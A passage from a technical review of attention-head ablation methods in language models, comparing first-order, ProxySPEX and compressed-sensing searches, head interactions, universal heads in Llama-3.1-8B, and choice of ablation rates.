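The first-order method did as much damage with fewer runs and over ten times as many candidates. It is clearly good enough for finding a handful of heads that a task depends on. But the comparison doesn't establish which method is more efficient in general. ProxySPEX had only 500 runs, a tenth of its original budget, and that is few for fitting interactions among 96 heads. It also searched only layers 14 to 16, which by the study's numbering contain the two heads that account for most of the damage. This restriction made the search easier but ruled out any useful heads elsewhere. Results also vary widely between seeds.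 Compressed sensing with 300 runs lowered the model's score by 41.1 points here but by 52.4 on average in the previous table.

More importantly, the comparison measures only the damage from removing five heads, so it doesn't test whether heads interact. A list of heads with strong individual effects can maximise that damage quite well, but it would miss heads that back each other up, like the name movers in GPT-2. In the GSM8K search, which used 100 runs and removed 2% of heads in each, each head was removed about twice. Any given pair was removed together 0.04 times on average, so most pairs were never removed together.

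Quirke (2026) tests the assumption that effects add up more directly in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, he selected five heads per task and measured every combination of them. On arithmetic and on questions about digits, the sum of the five single losses was 6% to 32% larger than the joint loss, measured in log-probability. Adding single effects is therefore a fair approximation for these heads. But he chose them for their large single effects, so they probably don't include backups.

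His results on sparsity were mixed. Random ablations recovered some of the dominant heads but not all of the five-head sets, and in several Llama and Mistral cases the effects declined gradually across heads instead of being concentrated in a few.

### When to distrust an estimate

A poor fit on held-out ablations is the clearest warning that the surrogate's interactions don't describe the network. Even a surrogate that fits well can be wrong about joint effects, so the strongest interactions are also worth measuring directly. Measuring the top 20 pairs takes at most 61 runs per prompt.

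If trees fit poorly, the interactions may still be sparse but not hierarchical, in which case SPEX could fit them well with more runs. If SPEX also fits poorly, there are probably too many large interactions for either method, or the outputs are too noisy.

Results can also depend on which masks are used. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads that the model needs for almost everything. Removing one of them, head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0), lowers accuracy on maths by 81 points. If the masks removed each head half the time, half of all runs would lack this head and be almost useless for studying the others. Removing the same head lowers accuracy by 45 points, to about chance, on MMLU, the test from which Butler and colleagues took their history questions. The head was one of the 96 in Butler and colleagues' first block, which may partly explain why single effects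 were more important there.

Smaller ablations avoid this problem but provide less information about joint effects. Quirke reduced the number of heads removed at a time from 32 to 8 to avoid it, and Bair and colleagues found that the best ablation rate varied between 1% and 5% depending on the model and task. Even at a suitable rate, the lists of heads were unstable. With 100 runs, only a third of the top five heads matched those found by testing every head once, and with 300 runs about half did. Bair and colleagues also tried replacing the outputs of their chosen heads with averages instead of zeros. GSM8K scores fell by 36 points with averages and 41 with zeros. This confirms that the chosen heads matter, but only a new search using averages could show whether the method would choose the same heads.
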